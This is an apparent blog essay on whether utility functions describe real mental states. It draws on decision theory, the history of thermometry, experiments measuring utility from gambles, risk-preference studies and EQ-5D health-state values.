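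The weak point of the argument is its reliance on "our best theories". Economists and psychologists have several respectable theories of choice that make different assumptions. Expected utility theory assumes that people have utilities for outcomes. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, values gains and losses from a reference point and replaces probabilities with decision weights. Other models replace utility maximization with simple rules, such as picking the gamble whose worst outcome is least bad. These theories cannot all be the true account of the same choice, a problem physicists do not face with electrons.

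*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, raises a different objection. It argues that if a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between what an agent encounters and what the agent does, then hypotheses about mental states amount to hypotheses about dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs. A believer in revealed preference could accept those too, so on this view there is no sharp line between the two camps. Realists can avoid this conclusion by claiming more, for example that the agent contains a distinct state which combines with many different beliefs, but then they need evidence for the extra claim.

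### The same choices with different numbers

Even a committed realist has to decide which numbers to be realistic about. Take the contestant's utilities, U, and define a second set of numbers, V = exp(U), where exp is the exponential function. Instead of averaging V in the usual way, rank lotteries by its probability-weighted geometric mean: raise each outcome's V to the power of its probability, and multiply the results. Then

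V(O₁)^p₁ × V(O₂)^p₂ × … × V(Oₙ)^pₙ = exp(p₁U(O₁) + p₂U(O₂) + … + pₙU(Oₙ)).

The sum in brackets on the right is the lottery's expected utility. Since exp(x) always rises with x, the new rule ranks every pair of lotteries the same way expected utility does.

| Option | U, with the ordinary average | V, with the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Radio | 0.4 | 1.49 |
| Bicycle | 0.7 | 2.01 |
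| Piano | 1 | 2.72 |
| Coin flip between radio and piano | (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 | √(1.49 × 2.72) = 2.01 |

The contestant is indifferent between the bicycle and the coin flip in both columns, and no choice between lotteries could be evidence for one column over the other. Yet V is not just U with a new zero and unit, because the bicycle is exactly halfway between the radio and the piano on U but closer to the radio on V. The theorem's uniqueness result does not exclude V, because it covers only functions whose values we combine by the ordinary average.

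When the outcomes are amounts of money and a person fits Bernoulli's assumption, U is the logarithm of their wealth in dollars, so V is the number of dollars. If this person has $10,000, they are indifferent between keeping it and taking a coin flip that would either double or halve it. On the U scale, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, which explains the person's caution. On the V scale, every dollar adds the same amount, and the caution comes from the rule for combining outcomes. We cannot tell from their choices between gambles whether they care less about extra money as they get richer or value every dollar equally and dislike risk.

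The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a similar point about degrees of belief in 2000. Elliott reconstructs it in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* by replacing each probability p with c = 9p + 1, so that an impossible event gets 1, a coin landing heads gets 5.5 and a certain event gets 10. These numbers are not probabilities, but they yield the same preferences if an outcome with utility u contributes cu − u to an option's score instead of pu. Every option's score is then nine times its expected utility. The contestant's coin flip scores (5.5 × 0.4 − 0.4) + (5.5 × 1 − 1) = 6.3, and the certain bicycle scores the same, 10 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 6.3.

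Zynda responded by treating as real, at most, what all such rival representations have in common. He argued that they share only an ordering of events by how likely the agent considers them. The same approach to utility would seem to take us back to Pareto's scale of preferences.

### What the agent has if not the numbers

Elliott's answer draws on the measurement of length. If you lay a 2-metre rod end to end with a 3-metre rod, the result is 5 metres long. We could instead record each length as 2 raised to the number of metres. The rods would then be 4 and 8, and we would multiply them to get the combined length, 32, which is 2⁵. Both systems describe the same rods, and we multiply in the second only because of how we chose to record length. If we change the numbers, we also have to change the laws that use them. A spring that needs 3 newtons for every metre of stretch needs 6 newtons for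 2 metres. If we record forces in the same way as lengths, we have to cube the number for the stretch instead of multiplying it by 3, which gives 4³ = 64, or 2⁶.

Elliott uses this to distinguish three kinds of realism. Numerical realists hold that at most one set of numbers is correct. Few people believe this about utility, since almost everyone agrees that we can choose the zero and unit. Scalar realists accept any change of scale that makes no difference while the rule stays fixed. They would treat U and 20U − 10 as the same utilities but V as a rival hypothesis about the agent. Structural realists, including Elliott, also allow the rule to change if the new theory has the same structure.

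Elliott defines "same structure" strictly, because otherwise any two theories that fit the same preferences would count as equivalent. The definition requires one fixed conversion from the old utilities to the new ones, and another from the old degrees of belief to the new ones. Any belief must still be able to combine with any utility function, and each converted pair must produce the same preferences as the original. V meets these conditions, since the exponential function converts the utilities and the beliefs stay the same. On Elliott's account, then, the contestant has neither U nor V, just as a rod has neither 2 nor 4 inside it. If realism is correct, the contestant has a set of desires in which the step from radio to bicycle matches the step from bicycle to piano, and we can write each step as adding 0.3 or as multiplying by about 1.35.

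So Zynda gave up too much. Addition represents a real relation between rods when we use metres, even though the two ways of recording length don't share it. Comparisons of steps in utility can represent something real in the same way, as long as we say which rule goes with the numbers.

Other rivals fail the test. Suppose Ann thinks rain tomorrow is 50% likely and values a prize equally in any weather. Ben thinks rain is only 25% likely, but a prize is worth twice as much to him as to Ann in rain, and two-thirds as much in dry weather. A prize that pays out only in rain adds 0.5 × 1 to Ann's total and 0.25 × 2 to Ben's, which are equal. A prize that pays out only in dry weather adds 0.5 × 1 and 0.75 × ⅔, which are also equal, so Ann and Ben make the same choices between all bets on the weather. But no single conversion turns Ann's utilities into Ben's, because what Ann values at 1 becomes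 2 in rain and ⅔ in dry weather. Elliott counts such a case as a real psychological difference, which seems right because Ann and Ben disagree about the chance of rain, but an as-if theorist who looks only at bets has to say that they do not differ.

Some inner differences between U and V remain on Elliott's account. Two clerks could give identical advice on gambles, one by multiplying and adding with a table of U, the other by taking powers and multiplying with a table of V. A visitor could see that their calculations differ. If each sometimes misread an entry by 0.1, their mistakes would also differ, because for the second clerk an error of that size matters more when the entry is small than when it is large. Decision theory describes how beliefs and desires are related to preferences but leaves open which procedure produces that relation, so identifying the procedure requires other evidence.

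### From a representation to a mind

A utility function can describe an agent's desires only if the agent has desires, and the representation theorems do not show that it does. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, observe that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but the machine is not one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, swaps his beliefs and utilities for Moriarty's while keeping his old preferences. Because those preferences still satisfy the axioms, the theorem still assigns Holmes his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe what he believes or wants.

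A realist might claim that the two do match in ordinary people. Meacham and Weisberg think this conflicts with what we know about people. Many of us would leave the room sooner than brush a cockroach off the desk, though we know it is harmless. Many would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. Counting every fear, impulse and bias as part of a person's utility would save the theory, but utility would then be just whatever is left of preference once we take out belief, and it would be trivial to say that people maximize it. Meacham and Weisberg mention a more modest position, that utility is a theoretical notion derived from everyday talk of desire and that psychologists will have to find out whether it is viable, which would make the realist reading a hypothesis that could turn out false.

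The choice of reading also affects how decision theory can be used as advice. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the realist reading is better for describing people, but that the other reading, on which utilities merely represent preferences, is indispensable for saying how people ought to choose. If utilities are real strengths of desire, the advice to maximize their average needs a defence, because someone could reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcome. The axioms do not supply that defence, since a person can satisfy them and still, like Holmes after the swap, fail to maximize the average of what they really want. If utilities only represent preferences, this problem disappears, because anyone who obeys the axioms automatically maximizes expected utility. However, the advice is then only to have preferences that fit together, which a person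 with terrible priorities can also do.

Bradley complains that decision theorists have rarely separated the problem of justifying their claims about rational belief and desire from the problem of measuring them. Okasha's conclusion suggests one reason to separate the two problems, which is that a single notion of utility may not be able to serve both purposes.

### Comparison with mass, voltage and temperature

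As cousin_it accepted, a true number need not be directly observable. Mass, voltage and temperature are not, and we infer them from their effects. Bathroom scales respond to a force, the needle of a traditional voltmeter responds to a current, and a thermometer shows the expansion of a liquid. We trust these inferences because each quantity has several effects, and they agree. The mass we infer from an object's weight also predicts how hard the object is to push. A battery's voltage predicts both how much current will flow through a given wire and how hot the wire will get. The theorems connect utility with only one kind of effect, preferences between options.

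Temperature may be the most useful comparison, because people measured it long before they agreed on what it was. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Seventeenth-century experimenters used thermoscopes, tubes in which air or a liquid moved as it got warmer. These showed which of two things was hotter but not by how much. People trusted them at first because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch, and later used them to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the thermoscope reading stays the same.

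Thermometer makers then adopted fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the distance between them into equal degrees. But mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both fixed points disagreed in between. Finding out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature seemed to require already knowing the temperature. In the 1770s Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts at the freezing and boiling points should give a mixture exactly halfway between, and mercury came closest to the expected readings. His method, however, assumed that a given amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees, which nobody could check without a reliable thermometer.

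In the 1840s Victor Regnault set such assumptions aside and tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined an absolute scale in terms of the work done by an ideal heat engine, which does not depend on the properties of any particular substance. Physicists could use the new theory to correct the air thermometers that had helped them develop it.

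Utility has followed part of the path that temperature took. Pareto's ordering is like a thermoscope reading, and the contestant's 0 and 1 are like the freezing and boiling points. De Luc found a midpoint by assuming that heat averages out when water is mixed, and Ramsey found one by assuming that utility averages out over a coin flip. Choosing between U and V raises the same question of what counts as halfway. Temperature measurement was also circular at this stage, so the circularity doesn't prove that utility is unreal. Thermometry got further because instruments began to agree and because a theory linked temperature to heat and work. Utility would need something similar, such as agreement between methods that do not all rely on gambles, or a law connecting it with something other than choice.

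The history of heat also gives realists reason for caution. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine, treating heat as a fluid, caloric, that flows from hot to cold without being used up. His central conclusion survives in modern physics, but caloric does not exist. A scientist who followed Dietrich and List's rule in 1824 might well have accepted caloric. Because they say "provisionally", the example does not refute them, but it shows that a quantity can be very useful in a successful theory without being real, and expected utility theory has been less successful than Carnot's.

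### Evidence that could favour one reading

On both readings, we would expect utilities to fit past choices, so a good fit does little to decide between them. It would be stronger evidence for realism if utilities stayed the same when beliefs changed. On Elliott's version of realism, beliefs and utilities are independent factors that jointly determine preference. The commuter who gave the taxi a utility of 0.9 should therefore still give it 0.9 after hearing about roadworks, and we should be able to predict the choice from that number at every new level of reliability. If we had to fit a new utility each time reliability changed, 0.9 would look like a summary of one morning's answers.

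An as-if theorist, who treats utility only as a tool for predicting choices, could also welcome a stable number, so the realist needs evidence from outside choice. If the utilities inferred from gambles also predicted how hard people work for an outcome, how long they hesitate and what they say they want, a common cause would be the natural explanation. An experiment that changed the supposed inner state and shifted choices by the amount the theory predicts would be stronger evidence. Brain recordings may help, though Dietrich and List warn against demanding that economics be reduced to neuroscience. They regard preferences as mental states that different arrangements of neurons could realize.

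The as-if reading would gain support if a utility function predicted people's choices well but people reached those choices by other means. Suppose someone compares only the worst outcomes, and in the gambles on offer this happens to favour the option with the higher expected utility. We could then predict their choices from utilities that play no part in producing them. Changing the best outcomes would reveal this, because the person would go on choosing as before. If no utility function fits people's choices even roughly, the as-if reading also loses support, because it needs a function that predicts what people do.

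## Measuring people's utility from choices between gambles

Experimenters began looking for utility functions that fit people's choices in the late 1940s, using dice and small change.

### The first utility curves

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, ran the first such experiment at Harvard in 1949 and published it in 1951. Moscati describes the procedure in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard each got a dollar per session to gamble with. The experimenters showed them a poker hand and a sum of money. Anyone who took the bet rolled five dice, won the money if the roll beat the hand, and otherwise lost 5 cents.

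Mosteller and Nogee gave "no change" a utility of 0 and the loss of 5 cents a utility of −1. Suppose a player can expect to beat the hand one time in three, and is indifferent to the bet when the prize is x. Then

⅓u(x) + ⅔ × (−1) = 0, so u(x) = 2.

Someone interested only in average winnings would be indifferent between taking and refusing the bet at a prize of 10 cents. A player who requires 13 cents has a utility curve that flattens as winnings grow. In practice, people take a bet on one occasion and refuse it on another, so the experimenters repeated their offers and looked for the prize at which a player accepted the bet half the time.

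The researchers obtained utility curves for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves tended to flatten, a sign of caution, while the guardsmen's tended to steepen. The Harvard Crimson reported that the students had insisted on fair odds before betting and the guardsmen had not.

Predicting new choices was harder. Mosteller and Nogee used each player's utility curve to predict which more complicated bets the player would take. These bets offered one prize for beating the weaker of two hands and another for beating both. Mosteller and Nogee judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", but right in their general direction.

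At Stanford in 1954, the philosophers Davidson and Suppes and the psychologist Siegel tried to improve on Mosteller and Nogee's Harvard experiment, and they published the results as a book in 1957. They had already criticized the Harvard design in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955). Almost every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so anyone who loved or hated gambling itself would have a distorted utility curve. Mosteller and Nogee had also assumed that players took the stated odds at face value.

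The Stanford subjects were 19 male students who had come to staple papers for a dollar an hour and agreed to gamble with their $2 wages instead. The experimenters wanted to use Ramsey's method, which requires an event that the subject considers as likely to happen as not. Coins failed because most subjects preferred to bet on one side. The experimenters succeeded with a die that had the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three.

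The experimenters set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at 1. One student was indifferent between a sure loss of 4 cents and a gamble with equal chances of winning 6 cents or losing some amount between 10 and 11 cents. Since ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1, losing that amount had a utility of −3. The experimenters then used choices between pairs of gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 3, −5 and 5, each as a range of a few cents.

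As with the contestant's bicycle and radio, the numbers could then fail a cross-check. An even chance of the outcomes worth 1 and −5 should be as good as an even chance of the outcomes worth −1 and −3, since both average −2. For 15 of the 19 students, the numbers passed every such check within the limits of the method. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

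The checks were easier to pass than this suggests. Some of the ranges were wide (for one student, the loss with a utility of −5 could be anywhere from 7 to 18 cents), and for a third of the subjects the experimenters had to shift an early amount by a cent or two before the check just described succeeded. Still, the curves contained information. Only 20 of the 60 ranges included the amount that would fit someone who cared only about average winnings. Eight students repeated the experiment days or weeks later, two of them twice, and the new ranges overlapped the old ones in 42 of 48 comparisons and matched them exactly in 23. Four of the six comparisons with no overlap came from one student, who had some trouble with the language.

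By the mid-1950s, experimenters had obtained numerical values of utility for a few dozen people and sums under a few dollars. Suppes himself said in 1961 that such studies were still "entirely too fragile" to support the claims sometimes made for utility theory. Nobody had yet measured the same people by both the Harvard and Stanford methods.

### Asking for an amount and asking for a chance

Later researchers mostly used two simpler kinds of question. In the first, the researcher fixes a gamble and varies a sure amount until the person is indifferent between them. That amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. Suppose you are indifferent between $35 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. With u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, expected utility theory gives $35 a utility of 0.5. Your certainty equivalent for an even chance of $35 or nothing then has a utility of 0.25, and your certainty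 equivalent for an even chance of $35 or $100 has a utility of 0.75.

To find a probability equivalent, the researcher fixes the sure amount and varies the chance of winning, as with the contestant's bicycle and piano. The researcher might ask what chance of winning $100, and otherwise nothing, is as good to you as $35 for certain. You have already said that an even chance of $100 is worth $35, so your answer should be 50%.

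Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, put linked questions like these to the same people, in both orders and for both gains and losses. They found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments. According to Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, the probability questions gave systematically higher utilities. For example, someone who says an even chance of $100 is worth $35 may later demand a 60% chance of $100 before giving up $35.

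Misjudging what a 50% chance is worth can't explain this, because the same misjudgement would affect both answers and the second would still be 50%. Hershey and Schoemaker also showed that random mistakes can bias a utility curve, but not in the pattern they observed. Their preferred explanation is that the probability question changes what people compare the outcomes with. When you're offered $35 for certain, you start to think of it as yours, and the gamble becomes a chance to gain $65 or lose $35. If every dollar matters equally to you, a 35% chance of $100 is as good as the certain $35. If you also count losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a common estimate, you need about a 55% chance.

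Certainty equivalents do not always agree with each other either. McCord and de Neufville (1986) write in *Lottery Equivalents* that one drawback of the conventional methods is that the utility function depends on the probabilities used in the questions.

### Choices that no utility function fits

The French economist Maurice Allais had already found a pair of choices in 1953 that causes trouble before anybody fits a curve. In dollars, the choices are:

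- $1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise.

Many people take the certain million in one case and the chance of $5 million in the other. If the utility of nothing is 0, taking the certain million means that u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m), or 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m). Taking the 10% chance of $5 million means that 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m). No utilities satisfy both inequalities. These preferences violate independence because the two choices differ only in whether both options include an additional 89% chance of $1 million.

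Kahneman and Tversky tried a version with smaller, imaginary sums in 1979. They found that 82% of respondents chose 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When they removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% chose the remaining 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400.

A theory that replaces probabilities with decision weights can accommodate the Allais choices, but preference reversals are harder for it to explain. In one example, a safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average winnings are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. Many people choose the safe bet but then name a higher price for the long shot. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling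 decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) found that 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features, but don't adjust far enough when the prize is $16. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. So even the order in which people rank the two bets depends on whether they are asked to price them or to choose between them, and order was the only part of utility that Pareto had kept.

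### One answer, several utilities

Let's return to the person who values an even chance of $100 at $35. To turn this answer into a utility, we need a theory of how people combine outcomes with probabilities. For prospect theory's decision weight, written w(p), Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

For gains, they estimated γ at 0.61, which makes the weight of a 50% chance about 0.42. The person's $35 then has a utility of 0.42 × 1 = 0.42.

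| Assumption | Weight on the 50% chance | Utility of $35 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prospect theory with γ = 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Every dollar is worth the same | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The last row shows the result if all of the person's caution comes from how they treat probabilities. Davidson and colleagues had pointed out that this assumption was no less plausible than the usual one, that all of it comes from utility. The single answer shows only that the weight and the utility are equal. If prospect theory is right, the utility curve has only about half the bend that expected utility theory implies.

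Preferences between lotteries could not settle the earlier choice between U and V, but they may help us choose between these theories, which make different predictions about other gambles. Expected utility theory, for instance, predicts that a researcher will find the same utility curve whether the questions use one-in-three or two-in-three chances.

### Cancelling the probabilities

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to avoid the problem. Their tradeoff method uses two fixed "reference outcomes", a better one R and a worse one r. The researcher starts with an outcome x₀ and looks for an outcome x₁ that makes the person indifferent between two gambles on the same event. One gives x₁ if the event happens and r if it does not. The other gives x₀ if it happens and R if it does not. If the event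 has a weight of w, whatever that is, then

w·u(x₁) + (1 − w)·u(r) = w·u(x₀) + (1 − w)·u(R),

which we can rearrange as

w[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w)[u(R) − u(r)].

The researcher then puts x₁ in the place of x₀ and looks for x₂. The right-hand side stays the same, so

w[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = w[u(x₁) − u(x₀)].

Now w cancels, and the step from x₁ to x₂ must add as much utility as the step from x₀ to x₁. Each further question adds another equal step. The steps are equal even if the person misjudges the probability or doesn't know it, provided that they give it the same weight every time.

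In one of Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, students and young doctors imagined having one of two diseases and chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. They did not know how likely each disease was. Starting from 6 years, the average answers of the 41 people in the final analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The gaps grow from 5.3 years to 8.4, so later years add less utility than earlier ones. Wakker and Deneffe left out 13 other people, most of whom had given incomplete or contradictory answers, which suggests that the questions are difficult.

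Some participants also answered probability-equivalent questions about the same outcomes, as did participants in a similar experiment about money. If expected utility theory were correct, the three numbers in each row of this table would be equal.

| Utility by tradeoffs | Average by probability equivalents, years of life | Average by probability equivalents, money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 |
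| 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

The first step covers a quarter of the distance from the worst outcome to the best when utility is measured by tradeoffs, but more than half when it is measured by probability equivalents for years of life. Differences this large could easily change a medical decision.

The tradeoff method also has weaknesses. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects all the later answers. And the weights cancel only if the person combines outcomes roughly as in expected utility theory or prospect theory.

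### Utility without gambles

All of the methods so far rely on gambles. In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) added a method without them, in an experiment with 47 French economics students. They began with tradeoffs, looking for the prize above 5,000 francs that would make a one-in-three chance of winning it, and otherwise 1,000 francs, as good as a one-in-three chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. After six such steps, the prize had reached an average of 26,068 francs, or a little over $4,000.

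The same students then compared amounts directly, with no choice and no risk. If their first step had been from 5,000 to 8,000 francs, for example, the researchers looked for an amount that seemed as great an improvement over 8,000 as 8,000 was over 5,000. The average amount did not differ significantly between the two methods at any step, even though most economists since Pareto have considered direct comparisons of improvements meaningless. If the methods agreed, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance between 12% and 21% of the time.

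The students might have used one simple trick for both tasks, such as adding a slightly larger sum each time. To check this, the researchers also asked 34 of them for certainty equivalents. Under expected utility theory, the answers for one-in-three chances gave the same curve again, but those for two-in-three chances gave a different one. Earlier studies had found that people typically give a two-in-three chance a weight of about 0.51 and a one-in-three chance a weight of about a third. With these weights, all four curves agreed.

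This agreement may be the best evidence that the utility of money doesn't just depend on one kind of question. The researchers took the weights from other people's experiments, so they did not tune them to make the curves match. The curves did not match under expected utility theory, which shows that the test could detect disagreement. But a difference can exist without being statistically significant. In the researchers' fitted curves, the sixth amount is 30,161 francs by direct judgement and 26,810 by tradeoffs, a gap of about an eighth. Both methods also shared their first step, the money was imaginary, and the agreement is between averages, so the methods may still disagree for individuals.

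### Whether the same people come out as cautious

The largest studies measure risk preference, a person's appetite for risk, rather than a whole utility curve. Under expected utility theory, a person's caution about money gambles corresponds to how their utility curve bends. So if different methods recover the same curve for each person, the people who look most cautious by one method should also look most cautious by another.

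In a 2017 study, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires, and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or inflating a simulated balloon that earns more as it grows but may burst. Answers to the questionnaires pointed to a general willingness to take risks, which was stable among the 109 people retested six months later. Behaviour in the tasks was only weakly related to this willingness. Andreas Pedroni and colleagues compared six behavioural measures of risk preference in the same 1,507 people. The measures gave different estimates of how cautious each person was and different rankings of who was more cautious than whom. Fitting prospect theory to each task did not remove the inconsistency, because the same person's parameters also varied from task to task.

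Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, which means that knowing someone's score on one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The averages within each type were higher:

| Type of measure | Correlation with others of its type | Reliability |
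|---|---|---|
| How willing people say they are to take risks | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| How often people report doing risky things | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour in gambles and similar tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The correlations between types were around 0.1 or lower. Reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, is much lower for the tasks than for questionnaires about personality or even passing moods. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores also fell as the time between tests grew, though less steeply for the tasks, whose correlations started lower.

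These figures do not test utility functions directly, since many of the measures concern things like smoking and dangerous driving, which nobody would use to infer a utility for money. But the tasks are of the type economists do use to infer utilities, and they agree poorly with each other.

### Explanations for the disagreement

Random error could explain much of this weak agreement. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.25, their results would have a correlation of only √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25 even if each person's true caution were the same in both. The observed correlation of 0.20 is not far below this maximum. Between tasks and self-described willingness, however, the maximum is √(0.25 × 0.61), or about 0.39, and the observed correlation is about 0.1. These calculations are rough because the averages come from different sets of measures. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability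 explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, and they doubt that low reliability is the main problem.

Errors in choosing can also be mistaken for risk preferences. Someone who picks at random takes the risky option about half the time, which in most tasks counts as risk-seeking. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis of 30 studies, uses this to explain why people with lower cognitive ability can seem more risk-seeking than they are.

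Complexity is a related explanation. Students at Stanford, where every gamble was an even chance, nearly always stuck to their choices, while people at Harvard, where the odds were more complicated, were less consistent. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea reported that people undervalue and overvalue some riskless payments much as they do lotteries, if working out the payment takes similar arithmetic. What looks like an attitude to risk might therefore be a way of coping with difficult arithmetic. Critics replied that the pattern came largely from participants who had misunderstood the instructions, so it is unclear how much complexity explains.

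Pedroni and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people construct their preferences when someone asks for them. They found that people did not follow the same strategy from one task to the next. Lichtenstein and Slovic's account of pricing is an example of how people could construct a preference. Construction would also explain why a single method can give stable results, as the Stanford retests did, while different methods disagree. People who construct an answer the same way each time will give the same answer, even if they had no preference before the question.

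Finally, there may be no single trait to measure. A person can be careful with savings and reckless on a motorcycle. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures agreed better when they concerned the same area of life. They also note that how often people take a risk depends partly on opportunity, since only people with access to a car can drive dangerously. These differences alone would do little to undermine the measurement of utility, because a utility function for money doesn't have to predict smoking. But they can't explain why two questions about the same $35 and $100 give different answers.

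I expect several of these explanations to be partly right. Asking the same person many times could help separate them. Averaging the answers should narrow the gap between methods if random error causes it, but will only make the gap clearer if people construct preferences to suit the question. The gap between certainty and probability equivalents looks like the second case because it runs mostly in one direction.

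### Looking for the error

By cousin_it's standards, these measurements do badly on agreement but better on treating disagreement as a sign of error. When the economists David Grether and Charles Plott heard about preference reversals, they suspected faulty experiments. In 1979 they reported that they had tried to remove the effect with real money and other controls, but it persisted. Like Grether and Plott, Hershey and Schoemaker did not simply declare both answers valid. They examined several possible causes, including regret, strategic answers and a fixation on either the probabilities or the prizes.

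The corrections found so far do not work for every kind of question. When Abdellaoui and colleagues asked students to match one gamble with another by adjusting a probability, correcting the answers with prospect theory moved the resulting utility curve further from those produced by other methods. The researchers suggested that such questions bias answers upwards, noted that the data were noisier, and left the details out of their main results. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested five methods of valuing health on 65 Spanish students and found that prospect theory improved on expected utility theory when one option was certain, but not when both were gambles.

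Metrologists face a simpler task when two balances disagree, because the cylinder's mass is the same on both. In these experiments the person is both what is being measured and part of the measuring instrument, and a new question may change what the person wants. There is also no agreed standard for correcting the results. Wakker and Deneffe would trust the 0.25 from tradeoffs over the 0.535 from probability equivalents, because the tradeoff method requires fewer assumptions about how people handle probabilities. That is a good reason, but it comes from a theory of choice that is still being tested.

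## Utility numbers from health surveys, happiness reports and brain recordings

cousin_it had never seen a concrete utility value used anywhere, but health economists publish whole tables of them. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) relies on such a table when it judges whether a treatment is worth its price.

### Health-state values in official use

On the scale described by NICE (2026), a utility of 1 represents perfect health and 0 represents being dead. Economists multiply the utility of each state of health by the time a person spends in it, and add up the results to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs:

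QALYs = u₁t₁ + u₂t₂ + … + uₙtₙ.

Patients use the EQ-5D questionnaire to rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each, from 1 (no problems) to 5 (the worst). A patient with slight pain and slight anxiety but no other problems is in state 11122. Its utility is 0.903 in the current UK table, or "value set" (Cheng and Li 2026, *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*). Ten years in this state therefore count as 9.03 QALYs.

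Suppose a treatment removes the pain but leaves the anxiety. The new state, 11112, has a utility of 0.959, so the patient gains 0.056 QALYs a year, or 0.56 over ten years if later years count as much as earlier ones. If the treatment costs an extra £11,200, it costs £20,000 per QALY. NICE uses the cost per QALY to compare treatments for very different illnesses.

So cousin_it was wrong about the first test, at least in health care. How much that matters depends on where 0.903 comes from.

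### From a question to a value

The standard gamble applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to health. A respondent imagines choosing between living in some state of health for the rest of their life and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them at once. The researcher varies p until the respondent is indifferent between the two, and that p is the utility of the state, just as 0.7 was the utility of the contestant's bicycle. According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, the method was the gold standard for years, but people have trouble with probabilities and may dislike risk.

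The time trade-off method uses years of life instead of probabilities. Respondents choose between ten years in a health state, followed by death, and a shorter time in full health. Someone who is indifferent at nine years gives the state a utility of 9/10 = 0.9. *The time horizon matters* notes that ten years is the usual period. Researchers could choose another, and the result depends only on the state if each year in it is equally bad however long it lasts. That may not hold for severe pain, which many people could put up with for a week but not for a decade.

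Some states seem worse than being dead, and no positive t can represent that. For these states, interviewers add ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and ask how many healthy years alone would be as good. If the answer is t, then 10 + 10u = t, so u = (t − 10)/10. The worst state on the questionnaire, 55555, has a utility of −0.567 in the UK value set, which corresponds to giving up 5.67 of the ten added healthy years to avoid the bad ones.

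*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) derives its values from 1,200 time trade-off interviews with a representative sample of the public. According to a summary of the work, the interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 possible health states, and each person valued only ten. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. The figure of 0.903 is thus a model's estimate of how the British public, on average, would value a state that most of those interviewed did not consider, and a patient who has been in that state for years might value it differently.

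### How far the methods and tables differ

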